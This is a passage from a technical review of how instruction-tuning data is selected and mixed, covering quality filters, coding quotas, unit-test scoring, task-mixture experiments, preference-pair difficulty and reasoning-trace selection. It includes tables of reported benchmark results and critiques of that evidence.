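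Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, generated ten solutions to each HumanEval problem and tried different ways of choosing one. Choosing at random gave a correct solution 62.6% of the time. Having GPT-4 read and judge the solutions raised this to 72.6%, and running tests written by another model raised it to 76.2%. GPT-4 therefore did much better than random choice by reading the code, but the ChatGPT model that rated Alpaca in 2023 was weaker, so its ratings of code may have been closer to random.

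**Removing leaked test problems.** A filter can also lower a HumanEval score without making the model worse at coding. Wang and colleagues found near-copies of HumanEval problems in several popular coding datasets. They removed the overlapping examples and retrained Llama 3 8B. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming contest problems that older training data can't contain.

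| Dataset | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

Removing 3.4% of Code-Feedback led to 12 fewer solved HumanEval problems, twice the largest gap in the 2025 filtering study, while performance on new problems rose slightly. With the other two datasets, both scores fell, so leakage may not fully explain those results. Leakage is also less likely for TuluTalk because the developers of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk had already removed examples that overlapped with benchmarks. The possibility of leakage is still a reason to test a filter on newer problems as well as on HumanEval.

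### Protecting code with quotas and relaxed thresholds

The simplest protection is a quota. Instead of one threshold for the whole pool, the developer sorts each task separately and keeps the same fraction of each. If the pool has n examples, the data budget is m, and task t has nₜ examples, the quota for that task is

mₜ = m × nₜ / n.

For coding in Alpaca this gives 9,229 × 718 / 52,002 = 127 examples. The filter had kept 85, so the developer would need 42 more from the examples that ChatGPT scored 4 or below. ChatGPT scored more than half of the dataset exactly 4, so choosing among the tied examples would require a second measure or a random draw.

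A quota preserves the share of coding examples, but that may not be enough, because it would still discard 591 of Alpaca's 718. If the absolute number matters more than the share, the developer could exempt coding from the filter and keep all 718, which would make up about 7% of the selected data. But this would also keep every faulty program that the filter was meant to remove.

No published experiment has tested quotas on AlpaGasus's data, but related methods have worked elsewhere. Ivison and colleagues got better results by cycling through the tasks than by ranking examples on an averaged score, and Xia and colleagues improved most of their results by selecting within clusters. Neither experiment used a quota to protect coding from a quality filter, so they support the general idea more than this use of it.

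Lowering the quality threshold for the whole dataset can undo the benefit of filtering. When Chen and colleagues lowered theirs from 4.5 to 4.0, the selected set grew from 9,000 to 39,000 examples. The model trained on the larger set beat the full-data model on two of the four test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. It also did worse than AlpaGasus.

The task-aware filter avoids this by relaxing the threshold only where a category has shrunk. It is easy to apply once the labels exist, and TuluTalk's results suggest that it does no harm. But if coding kept its share of the strict set, the filter would have added no coding examples, and the four extra HumanEval problems would be due to examples of other tasks or to chance. A developer who cares about coding should count the coding examples before and after filtering, which takes little work and shows whether coding has lost coverage.

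### Checking code by running it

Quotas and relaxed thresholds control how many coding examples survive, but the general quality score still determines which ones. Wang and colleagues replaced that score with unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and check its output. They used the tests to select training data for XCoder, a family of coding models based on Llama 3.

Their method otherwise broadly follows DEITA's, with a similar complexity scorer and near-duplicate filter. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reads each instruction and response and writes 12 unit tests. The quality score is the number of tests that pass when run. The researchers then combine quality and complexity in a weighted sum instead of multiplying them. They applied the method to a pool of 336,000 coding examples.

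The generated tests are often wrong. When the researchers ran them on HumanEval's reference solutions, which are correct, only 78.7% of the tests passed. At that rate, a correct program would pass about 9.4 of its 12 tests on average. If the errors are independent, it would pass all 12 only about 6% of the time, so rejecting every program that fails a test would discard nearly all the correct code. Counting passes works better because a faulty program usually fails more tests than a correct one. This also explains why Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate at judging a single solution, while the tests were better at picking the best of ten.

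The researchers measured what each part of the method added by training Llama 3 8B on different selections and testing it on LiveCodeBench:

| Selection | 40,000 examples | 80,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Complexity | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Complexity and unit tests | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Complexity, unit tests and diversity | 16.5 | 16.8 |

Adding unit tests raised scores by 1.7 and 1.8 points at the two sizes. The scores are consistent with a test of 400 problems, which would make each gain only seven problems, or about one standard error. Seeing the gain at both sizes makes it somewhat more credible. The evidence for the combined method is stronger. Models trained on 40,000 examples chosen this way solved about 20 more problems than models trained on randomly selected examples, and those trained on 80,000 matched models trained on a random sample of 320,000.

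Every example in XCoder's data pool was a coding example, so the researchers didn't test whether using unit tests for code and a general score for everything else would protect coding ability in a mixed chat dataset. They also compared unit tests with GPT-4 only for choosing solutions to HumanEval problems. They didn't train a model on data selected by GPT-4, which would be a more relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether the tests are worth the computing. Writing 12 tests for each of 336,000 examples means generating about 4 million tests with a large model.

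Unit tests also apply to only some coding requests. They can check a function with a definite output, but they can't easily assess an explanation of an error message or advice on organising a project. A filter that relied on unit tests alone could remove such explanations and advice, creating a new imbalance within the coding data.

Code that runs correctly isn't always good training data either. StarCoder2-Self-Align, one of the datasets in the comparison, had already been filtered to remove examples that didn't execute correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 37.8 on HumanEval after training on its 50,000 examples, compared with 54.3 after training on Magicoder-OSS-Instruct, which has 75,000 examples with responses by GPT models. The datasets differ in size and in which models wrote the responses, so the comparison isn't evidence against execution checks. It suggests that passing tests is a minimum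 standard for coding examples, and that the choice of tasks and the strength of the model writing the answers can matter more.

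## Experiments that vary the balance of a dataset

A quality filter changes the mixture of tasks as a side effect, so it is hard to tell whether a change in coding ability comes from the quality of the examples it keeps or from the new mixture. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the balance themselves and training a model at each setting. They have done this for the balance between quality and diversity, and for the shares of chat, code, mathematics and other tasks.

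### Weighing quality against diversity

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced QDIT, one of the selection strategies that Yang and colleagues later used to build their datasets. It builds a selection one example at a time. If A is the set selected so far, each remaining candidate a gets the score

f(a | A) = (1 − α) × d(a | A) + α × q(a),

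where q(a) is the candidate's quality, d(a | A) is the amount by which adding it would raise the facility location value, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The method adds the candidate with the highest score, recalculates d for the rest and repeats. With α = 1 it ranks by quality alone, as AlpaGasus did, and with α = 0 it ignores quality.

Suppose one candidate has a quality score of 0.9 and a diversity gain of 0.2, while another has 0.7 and 0.8. With a quality weight of α = 0.7, they score 0.69 and 0.73, so the second ranks higher. Raising α to 0.9 changes the scores to 0.83 and 0.71, which puts the first ahead. Quality also counts for more as selection proceeds, because diversity gains shrink as the selected set comes to represent more of the pool, while quality scores stay the same.

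Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B on selections from five data pools. They used ChatGPT's ratings as the quality score for Alpaca and a reward model's scores for the other four. Claude 2 compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. The table gives winning scores, where 1 means the two models are even. The second figure in each cell covers only the 10% of prompts with the lowest reward scores.

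| Pool and number selected | Random | Quality alone | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 | 1.14 / 1.07 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.23 / 1.28 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 10,000 | 1.11 / 1.06 | 1.20 / 1.05 | 1.22 / 1.15 |
| Three datasets mixed, 10,000 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 1.03 / 0.92 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.74 |

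QDIT has a higher average than selecting for quality alone on all five pools, but by less than 0.03 on four of them. On the hardest prompts, it scores 0.05 to 0.11 higher on four pools and slightly lower on the fifth. Diversity therefore seems to help mainly where a model would otherwise do badly. Better coverage is a plausible reason, since QDIT's selections contained the closest match to a test instruction more often than the quality-only selections did.

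When the researchers varied α, values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 usually gave the best average and worst-case results, and performance dropped significantly at 0.1 and at 1. A developer therefore doesn't need to tune the weight very precisely. But α depends on the units of the two terms, so 0.7 may give quite a different balance with a different quality scorer.

Bukharin and colleagues also tried a near-duplicate filter much like DEITA's, and a version that took equal numbers from each cluster. Both did slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the hardest prompts, so removing near-duplicates doesn't seem to be enough.

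Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, multiply the two properties instead of adding them, and measure diversity by wording. Their method, GraphFilter, uses a bipartite graph, which has two groups of nodes and links only between the groups. One group contains the instructions, the other contains every phrase of one to three words, and a link means that the instruction contains the phrase. Selection works as follows:

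1. Add up the weights of the phrases linked to each instruction. A phrase's weight is the number of times it occurs in the instruction multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of instructions in the pool and n is the number that contain the phrase. Rare phrases therefore count for more.
2. Multiply this sum by the example's quality score, for which Wu and colleagues use IFD, in its perplexity form.
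3. Select the example with the highest product.
4. Delete its phrases from the graph, so that no other instruction gets credit for them, and start again.

The researchers selected 10,000 examples from a synthetic pool of 300,000 and fine-tuned three base models. Averaged over six benchmarks, GraphFilter beat random selection by 2.0 to 2.8 points and the best of the other methods by 0.7 to 1.0. The sum in step 1 favours long instructions, but selecting the longest instructions did worse than random selection with all three models, so length alone can't explain the gain.

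With Llama 3 8B, the full method scored 48.0, compared with 46.6 without the quality score, 46.8 without the phrase weights and 45.5 for random selection. But when Wu and colleagues replaced IFD, the method's quality score, with DEITA's quality score or a reward model, the results were 46.7 and 46.6, about the same as with no quality score. IFD measures difficulty more than quality, so these results support combining difficulty with diversity more than they support combining quality with diversity.

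The best single measure also depended on the data budget. IFD did well with 1,000 or 5,000 examples, while selecting for a wide range of InsTag labels did poorly with small budgets but overtook IFD with larger ones. The mixture experiments are more informative about coding, because coding questions are only a small part of the tests in this study and in Bukharin and colleagues' study. Neither study used HumanEval or another benchmark that runs the code.

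### Mixing chat, code and older language tasks

In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on every combination of Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and P3, using 20,000 examples from each. P3 is a collection of older language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. GPT-4 graded chat ability on eight qualities, including completeness and readability, and the researchers scaled the scores to 100. Each table cell gives the 7B result and then the 13B result.

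| Training data | Six language benchmarks | HumanEval | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 / 58.8 | 13.7 / 15.4 | not graded |
| Alpaca | 56.9 / 61.0 | 13.5 / 15.1 | 60.6 / 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 / 60.7 | 16.2 / 17.9 | 57.4 / 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 / 61.1 | 4.6 / 0.3 | 45.8 / 47.8 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 / 59.5 | 17.5 / 17.1 | 61.2 / 65.6 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 / 61.0 | 13.8 / 8.3 | 58.2 / 61.0 |
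| CodeAlpaca and P3 | 57.9 / 61.9 | 16.8 / 18.2 | 54.2 / 58.2 |
| All three | 57.1 / 61.0 | 16.0 / 20.2 | 59.6 / 61.4 |

Adding code to Alpaca raised the chat score by 0.6 and 1.6 points, while adding P3 lowered it by 2.4 and 3.0. The combined sets contain two or three times as much data, which could explain the small gains from code but not easily the losses from P3.

Training on P3 alone left the 13B model almost unable to solve HumanEval problems, but including CodeAlpaca in the mixture prevented this. The model had probably learned to give very short answers rather than forgotten how to program, and a modest amount of code data corrected the habit. A filter that removes tasks like P3's could therefore improve chat and coding scores even if the examples it removes are no worse than those it keeps.

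### How mathematics, code and chat scale

Wang and colleagues used only small datasets. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of data from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics solutions, Code Alpaca and ShareGPT.

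Trained separately, the three abilities scaled differently:

- Mathematics kept improving as the data grew, at every model size.
- Chat ability appeared with roughly 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, much as the LIMA experiments suggested.
- Coding followed no regular pattern in the two smaller models. In the largest, it rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor.

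Mixing the three datasets helped when each was tiny and hurt when each was large. The gain isn't surprising, since the mixture provides more training data in total. The loss shows that the datasets conflict, because the mixture contains all the data used to train the single-skill model. The table compares training strategies on the full datasets, listing results for the 7B, 13B and 33B models in that order.

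| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data for that skill | 49.1 / 51.4 / 57.9 | 18.4 / 17.1 / 26.8 | 5.88 / 6.13 / 6.63 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 / 50.9 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 19.5 / 18.9 | 5.76 / 5.73 / 6.07 |
| Code and mathematics, then chat | 32.6 / 40.5 / 44.2 | 15.2 / 18.3 / 24.4 | 6.02 / 5.93 / 6.43 |
| Code and mathematics, then chat with a little of both | 41.9 / 46.5 / 56.4 | 17.7 / 19.5 / 25.0 | 6.08 / 6.03 / 6.73 |

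Mixing reduces mathematics performance only slightly. In coding, the largest model solves 13 fewer HumanEval problems and the smallest solves 6 fewer, but the middle one solves 4 more, so the evidence that mixing harms coding is inconsistent.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the amount or the ratio of data matters by keeping the code and mathematics data fixed while varying the amount of chat data, then doing the reverse. Mathematics and chat scores barely changed, so they conclude that performance on a skill depends on the amount of data for that skill, and hardly at all on its share of the total. Their results for the largest model fit this conclusion less well, because its MT-Bench score dropped by 0.56 when they added all the code and mathematics data to the same chat data.

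Coding was the exception, since HumanEval scores fluctuated as the amount of chat data changed. ShareGPT contains a lot of code in a different style from Code Alpaca's, and Dong and colleagues suspected that this code interfered with Code Alpaca. When they removed the chats about code and mathematics, cutting ShareGPT from 86,000 examples to 63,000, the conflict between the skills eased.

If the amount of mathematical data matters more than its share of the dataset, a filter that removes 80% of a pool can weaken a model's mathematical ability even if it leaves the proportions unchanged.

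The last row of the table shows the researchers' own strategy. They train on all the code and mathematics first, then on the chat data with 1/256 of the code and mathematics mixed back in. For Code Alpaca, that is only about 80 examples. Compared with a second stage of pure chat, this mixture recovered 6 to 12 points on GSM8K without lowering MT-Bench scores. The HumanEval gains are one to four problems, so they are much less certain.

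### Removing or adding one ingredient

Developers of open models have run similar tests on their real training mixtures. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports the effects of removing one kind of data at a time and retraining Llama 3.1 8B. WildChat supplied most of the varied chat data. The "persona" data consists of problems that language models wrote to suit descriptions of different people, and it targets mathematics, coding and precise instruction following.

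| Removed | Average | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 84.5 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Five training runs on the full mixture with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so these drops in the average are larger than the variation between seeds. Most of each drop comes from lower scores on the skill that the removed data taught. Removing the mathematics data left chat and coding scores almost unchanged, so the large share of mathematics in Tülu 3 wasn't lowering those scores.

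The evidence on coding is weaker. The developers credit the persona data with improving the HumanEval score, which fell by 1.7 points without it. But the score fell by the same amount without the safety data, which has nothing to do with programming. (They also write that GSM8K fell without the persona data, though their table shows a small rise.) They didn't remove all the coding data, which would have been the most useful test of what happens when a filter depletes code.

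*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model, instead starts with 100,000 reasoning examples, some of them coding problems, and adds as many as 100,000 examples of one other kind.

| Added | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Chats from WildChat and OpenAssistant | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Persona-based precise instructions | 25.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
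| Safety data | 31.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Multilingual data | 30.5 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Verified reasoning problems | 39.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 53.4 |

HumanEval scores fell in four of the five cases, by as much as 10.4 points, although the developers hadn't removed any code. That is a larger drop than either filtering study found. But MBPP scores rose in two of those four cases and fell by less than 2 points in the other two. A model that had become worse at Python should have done worse on both benchmarks, so a developer who relied on HumanEval alone could wrongly conclude that chat data harms coding.

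General data can also preserve some chat ability during specialised training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 20.0 on AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning it only on mathematics lowered that score to 1.2, while fine-tuning it on a mixture of mathematics and general data lowered it to 11.2. The scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were almost the same (21.2 and 21.1). With code in place of mathematics, the AlpacaEval score was 4.0 without general data and 10.0 with it.

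*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from the Chinese company ZTE, compares training on a mixture of data with training on each type alone, using a newer model, Qwen3 8B. The mixture had 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 coding examples and 89,000 other examples. The model trained on it averaged 61.0 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 56.6 for 100,000 mathematics examples, 54.9 for 100,000 coding examples and 59.3 for 150,000 other examples.

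Much of that lead comes from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the mixture scored 61.5 and mathematics alone 26.3. The ZTE team warns that some of its general examples may resemble those puzzles. Without ZebraLogic, the four averages are 60.9, 59.7, 58.1 and 58.9, so the mixture still leads, but by much less.

On LiveCodeBench, the mixture scored 23.7 and the pure coding set, with six times as many coding examples, scored 23.4. The general examples alone, with no dedicated code, scored 22.8, so this base model may have learned most of its programming before fine-tuning.

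The choice of coding examples mattered more than their number. Training on those with the highest IFD gave a LiveCodeBench score 6.0 points below that of Qwen's own chat model, while training on those with the lowest IFD gave a score 0.9 points above it. In mathematics, the examples with the highest IFD worked better, raising the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 3.8 points, compared with 1.7 for those with the lowest. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, but the coding result is a good reason not to apply one difficulty threshold to a whole pool.

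Filtering for correctness had no such drawback. When the team removed the 7% of examples in one selection whose answers failed verification, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 25.8 to 27.0 and the IFEval score from 81.2 to 83.4.

### Predicting mixture weights from small runs

Most developers still find their mixture by trial and error. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for instance, reports that too large a share of long reasoning examples weakened instruction following, so its developers adjusted the shares over several rounds. Testing every possible mixture at full size would take far too much compute.

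Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate the best weights from small runs. They call each kind of data a domain and assume that the model's loss on held-out examples from domain i follows

Lᵢ = Cᵢ × (Nᵢ + kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where Nᵢ is the number of training tokens from that domain and N is the total. The term with kᵢ converts data from the other domains into an equivalent amount of data from this one. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The method has five steps:

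1. Train the model on a small, equal sample from each domain and measure the loss on each.
2. Change the amount from one domain to a third, a half, twice and three times the original, keeping the others fixed, and train again each time. Do this for every domain.
3. Use the five losses for each domain to estimate its constants C, k, α, β and E.
4. Find the shares that minimise the sum of the predicted losses at the full data budget.
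5. Train the final model with those shares.

Three domains require 13 small runs and six require 25. Estimating five constants from five measurements leaves no data to check the fit, so the formula needs testing on new mixtures. Li and colleagues did this with chat, code and mathematics, using four models and three data budgets. They compared their weights with 21 mixtures from a grid. On average, models trained with their weights had a perplexity only 0.66% higher than those trained on the best of the 21.

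That is less impressive than it sounds, because the loss isn't very sensitive to the mixture. With the constants reported for Llama 3.2 3B, doubling a domain's effective data reduces the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 3%. Many mixtures will therefore have a loss close to that of the best one.

They then reweighted Tülu 3, whose developers had set the shares by hand, and kept the total amount of data the same. The table gives averages over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety.

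| Mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's original shares | 50.1 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Equal tokens from each domain | 49.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Equal examples from each domain | 47.7 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
| Optimised shares | 50.4 | 63.8 | 68.0 |

The optimised shares beat the hand-set ones by 0.3, 2.7 and 3.6 points. Both Llama gains depend on HumanEval, where the 70B model improved from 44.5 to 68.3. Its 44.5 with the hand-set shares is lower than the 8B model's 47.0 with the same shares, so something probably went wrong in that run or its grading. Without HumanEval, the optimised shares do worse than the hand-set ones on both Llama models, by 1.1 and 1.5 points. This is partly because IFEval scores fell by 6 and 14 points. The optimised mixture required more instruction-following data than Tülu 3 contained, so the researchers repeated examples, and the models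 may have overfitted to them.

The gain on Qwen is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a single benchmark. However, giving each domain an equal number of examples did slightly better on Qwen and required no pilot runs. On a second collection, Orca, a lower predicted loss didn't lead to better benchmark results. Li and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the domains are skills and the held-out examples resemble the intended use.

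RegMix searches for the weights by training many small models on different mixtures and fitting a regression that predicts how a new mixture will perform. This is practical in pretraining, where the trial models can be tiny, but less so in fine-tuning, where each trial has to start from a pretrained model. *FastMix* (2026) instead adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and reports better results than RegMix and a similar method, CLIMB, on fine-tuning data from eight domains. The comparison somewhat favours FastMix, because the researchers had the resources to train only 64 trial models for each of the other two methods, which normally use hundreds.

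## Whether the measures carry over to preference pairs, reasoning traces and safety behaviour

Most of the evidence so far comes from fine-tuning on ordinary chats and single-answer tasks. Developers also train models on preference pairs, long reasoning traces and agent transcripts, and they need the finished model to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests. Quality, diversity and complexity still matter in these settings, but their measures change, and so do some of the results.

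### How preference pairs work

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the current model π with a frozen copy from before this training, π_ref, and uses the change in a response's probability as its reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

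where β is a constant. If Δ is the reward gap, r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋), the loss on the pair is

−log σ(Δ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log probability of the chosen response has risen by 10, while that of the rejected one has fallen by 10. The gap is then 2 and the loss is 0.13. If neither has changed, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model has moved towards the rejected response and the gap is −1, the loss is 1.31.

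Developers often select for response quality when they build the pairs. In UltraFeedback, for example, several models answer each instruction, an automatic scorer rates the answers, and the best and worst form a pair. Later selection therefore mostly concerns difficulty, meaning how hard it is for the model to tell the two responses apart. A pair can be hard even when its instruction is trivial.

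### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too hard for a given model and make it worse. To check first that difficulty is stable, they recorded the training step after which the reward gap stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 held-out pairs. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 training runs with four models and different samples of data.

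Recording that step for a whole dataset would take too much compute, so they used a substitute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. The averages had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the learning order.

Selective DPO trains only on the pairs with the lowest losses, in order from easiest to hardest. The table compares training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO on all of it.

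| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 8.0 |

These gains are much larger than most gains from selecting chat data, but the comparison with training on all pairs has weaknesses. Gao and colleagues took the all-pairs scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap. The table also has no model trained on a random half of the pairs. The researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO favours long responses, and correcting for length reduces the gain on Mistral from 16.4 points to 12.0 and on Llama from 9.8 to 6.7.

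Their own controlled runs are better evidence. With four models and two datasets, training on only the easier pairs beat training on all the pairs. Shuffling the easier pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order of the rest.

Hard pairs might simply be mislabelled. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. That test is crude, because if a third of those labels were wrong, swapping them all would make two thirds wrong. Swapping only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores is a more convincing test, and it raised the length-corrected win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain little of the harm from hard pairs.

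With Qwen2.5 models on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to learn from harder pairs. A developer therefore can't use the same threshold for every model. Difficulty scores from a 3-billion-parameter model did help a 7-billion one, but slightly less than the 7-billion model's own scores did. Getting a model's own scores means training six models on half the data each, which takes as much computing as training three on all of it.

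*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of open preference datasets, supports removing doubtful pairs. In 20 to 30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Filtering on these scores and on prompt quality consistently improved performance across models and benchmarks. Pairs with better prompts also tend to have larger reward margins between the chosen and rejected responses.

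### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They calculate each pair's reward gap with a Llama 3 model that has already been preference-tuned, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They reason that the model learns little from pairs it already separates well, because the size of the training update is proportional to σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. This factor is 0.12 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of 0.

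The experiments used DPO to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on preference pairs selected from four datasets. Each selection method kept 10% of the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Random | Smallest gaps | ZIP | DiverseEvol | Selective DPO | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
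| Skywork (77,000) | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Selecting the smallest gaps beat random selection on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test prompts, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but four in the same direction are more credible. The two diversity methods from chat data did not transfer well. ZIP beat random selection on two datasets, and DiverseEvol did so on one.

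The two papers' different terms obscure how directly they contradict each other. The loss −log σ(Δ) falls as the gap Δ rises, so when the same models score the pairs, those with the smallest gaps have the highest losses. If both teams had used the same models, Qi and colleagues would train on the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. Both teams used UltraFeedback, so the dataset can't explain the disagreement.

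Their theoretical argument doesn't settle it either. It assumes that gaps are at least zero, but the method ranks pairs by the signed value, so it selects pairs with negative gaps first. If as many labels are doubtful as *When Data is the Algorithm* found, the selected 10% may contain many wrongly labelled pairs.

The poor results for Selective DPO in the table are weak evidence of how the method performs at its intended setting. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback and warned that keeping too small a share leaves only the simplest pairs, but Qi and colleagues kept a tenth. Qi and colleagues may also have tested a different version, since they describe the method as using reward-model uncertainty and Gao and colleagues do not.

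These results may differ because the right difficulty depends on the model. Gao and colleagues started from models fine-tuned only on UltraChat, while Tülu 3's SFT model had been trained on a large and varied mixture and may have been able to benefit from harder pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a pair's value depends on the model, the training settings and the objective as well as on the data. None of these studies tested the idea by applying both rules to both kinds of model. Until someone does, higher difficulty is not a safe rule for preference pairs, whereas in chat data higher complexity usually helped a little.

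### A thousand reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer, often thousands of tokens long. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested whether a LIMA-sized dataset of traces could teach a model to reason. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They then narrowed the pool to 1,000 examples, called s1K:

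1. For quality, they removed examples with API errors or formatting faults, which left 51,581. They accepted 384 examples from datasets they trusted without further filtering.
2. For difficulty, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions into fields such as geometry and biology. They then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew one question from it, favouring those with long traces.

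Quality here has little to do with correctness, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1K to be right. In the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), one of the s1K researchers, takes this as a sign that the model learns patterns of reasoning from the traces rather than the answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K and on four alternatives. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, MATH500 has 500, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference from s1K, in percentage points, based on 10,000 resamples of the test questions.

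| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 (−27 to −3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

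Before this training, the model scored 26.7, 84.0 and 49.0. Training on any 1,000 traces therefore produced most of the improvement on MATH500, and the choice of traces mattered mainly on AIME.

The AIME results are less certain than the intervals imply. The s1K model solved 15 problems and the random-selection model solved 11. Even if the s1K model solved all 11 of those problems, two equally good models would split the other four this unevenly one time in eight. The bootstrap is unreliable when so few problems separate the models, and it leaves out variation between training runs.

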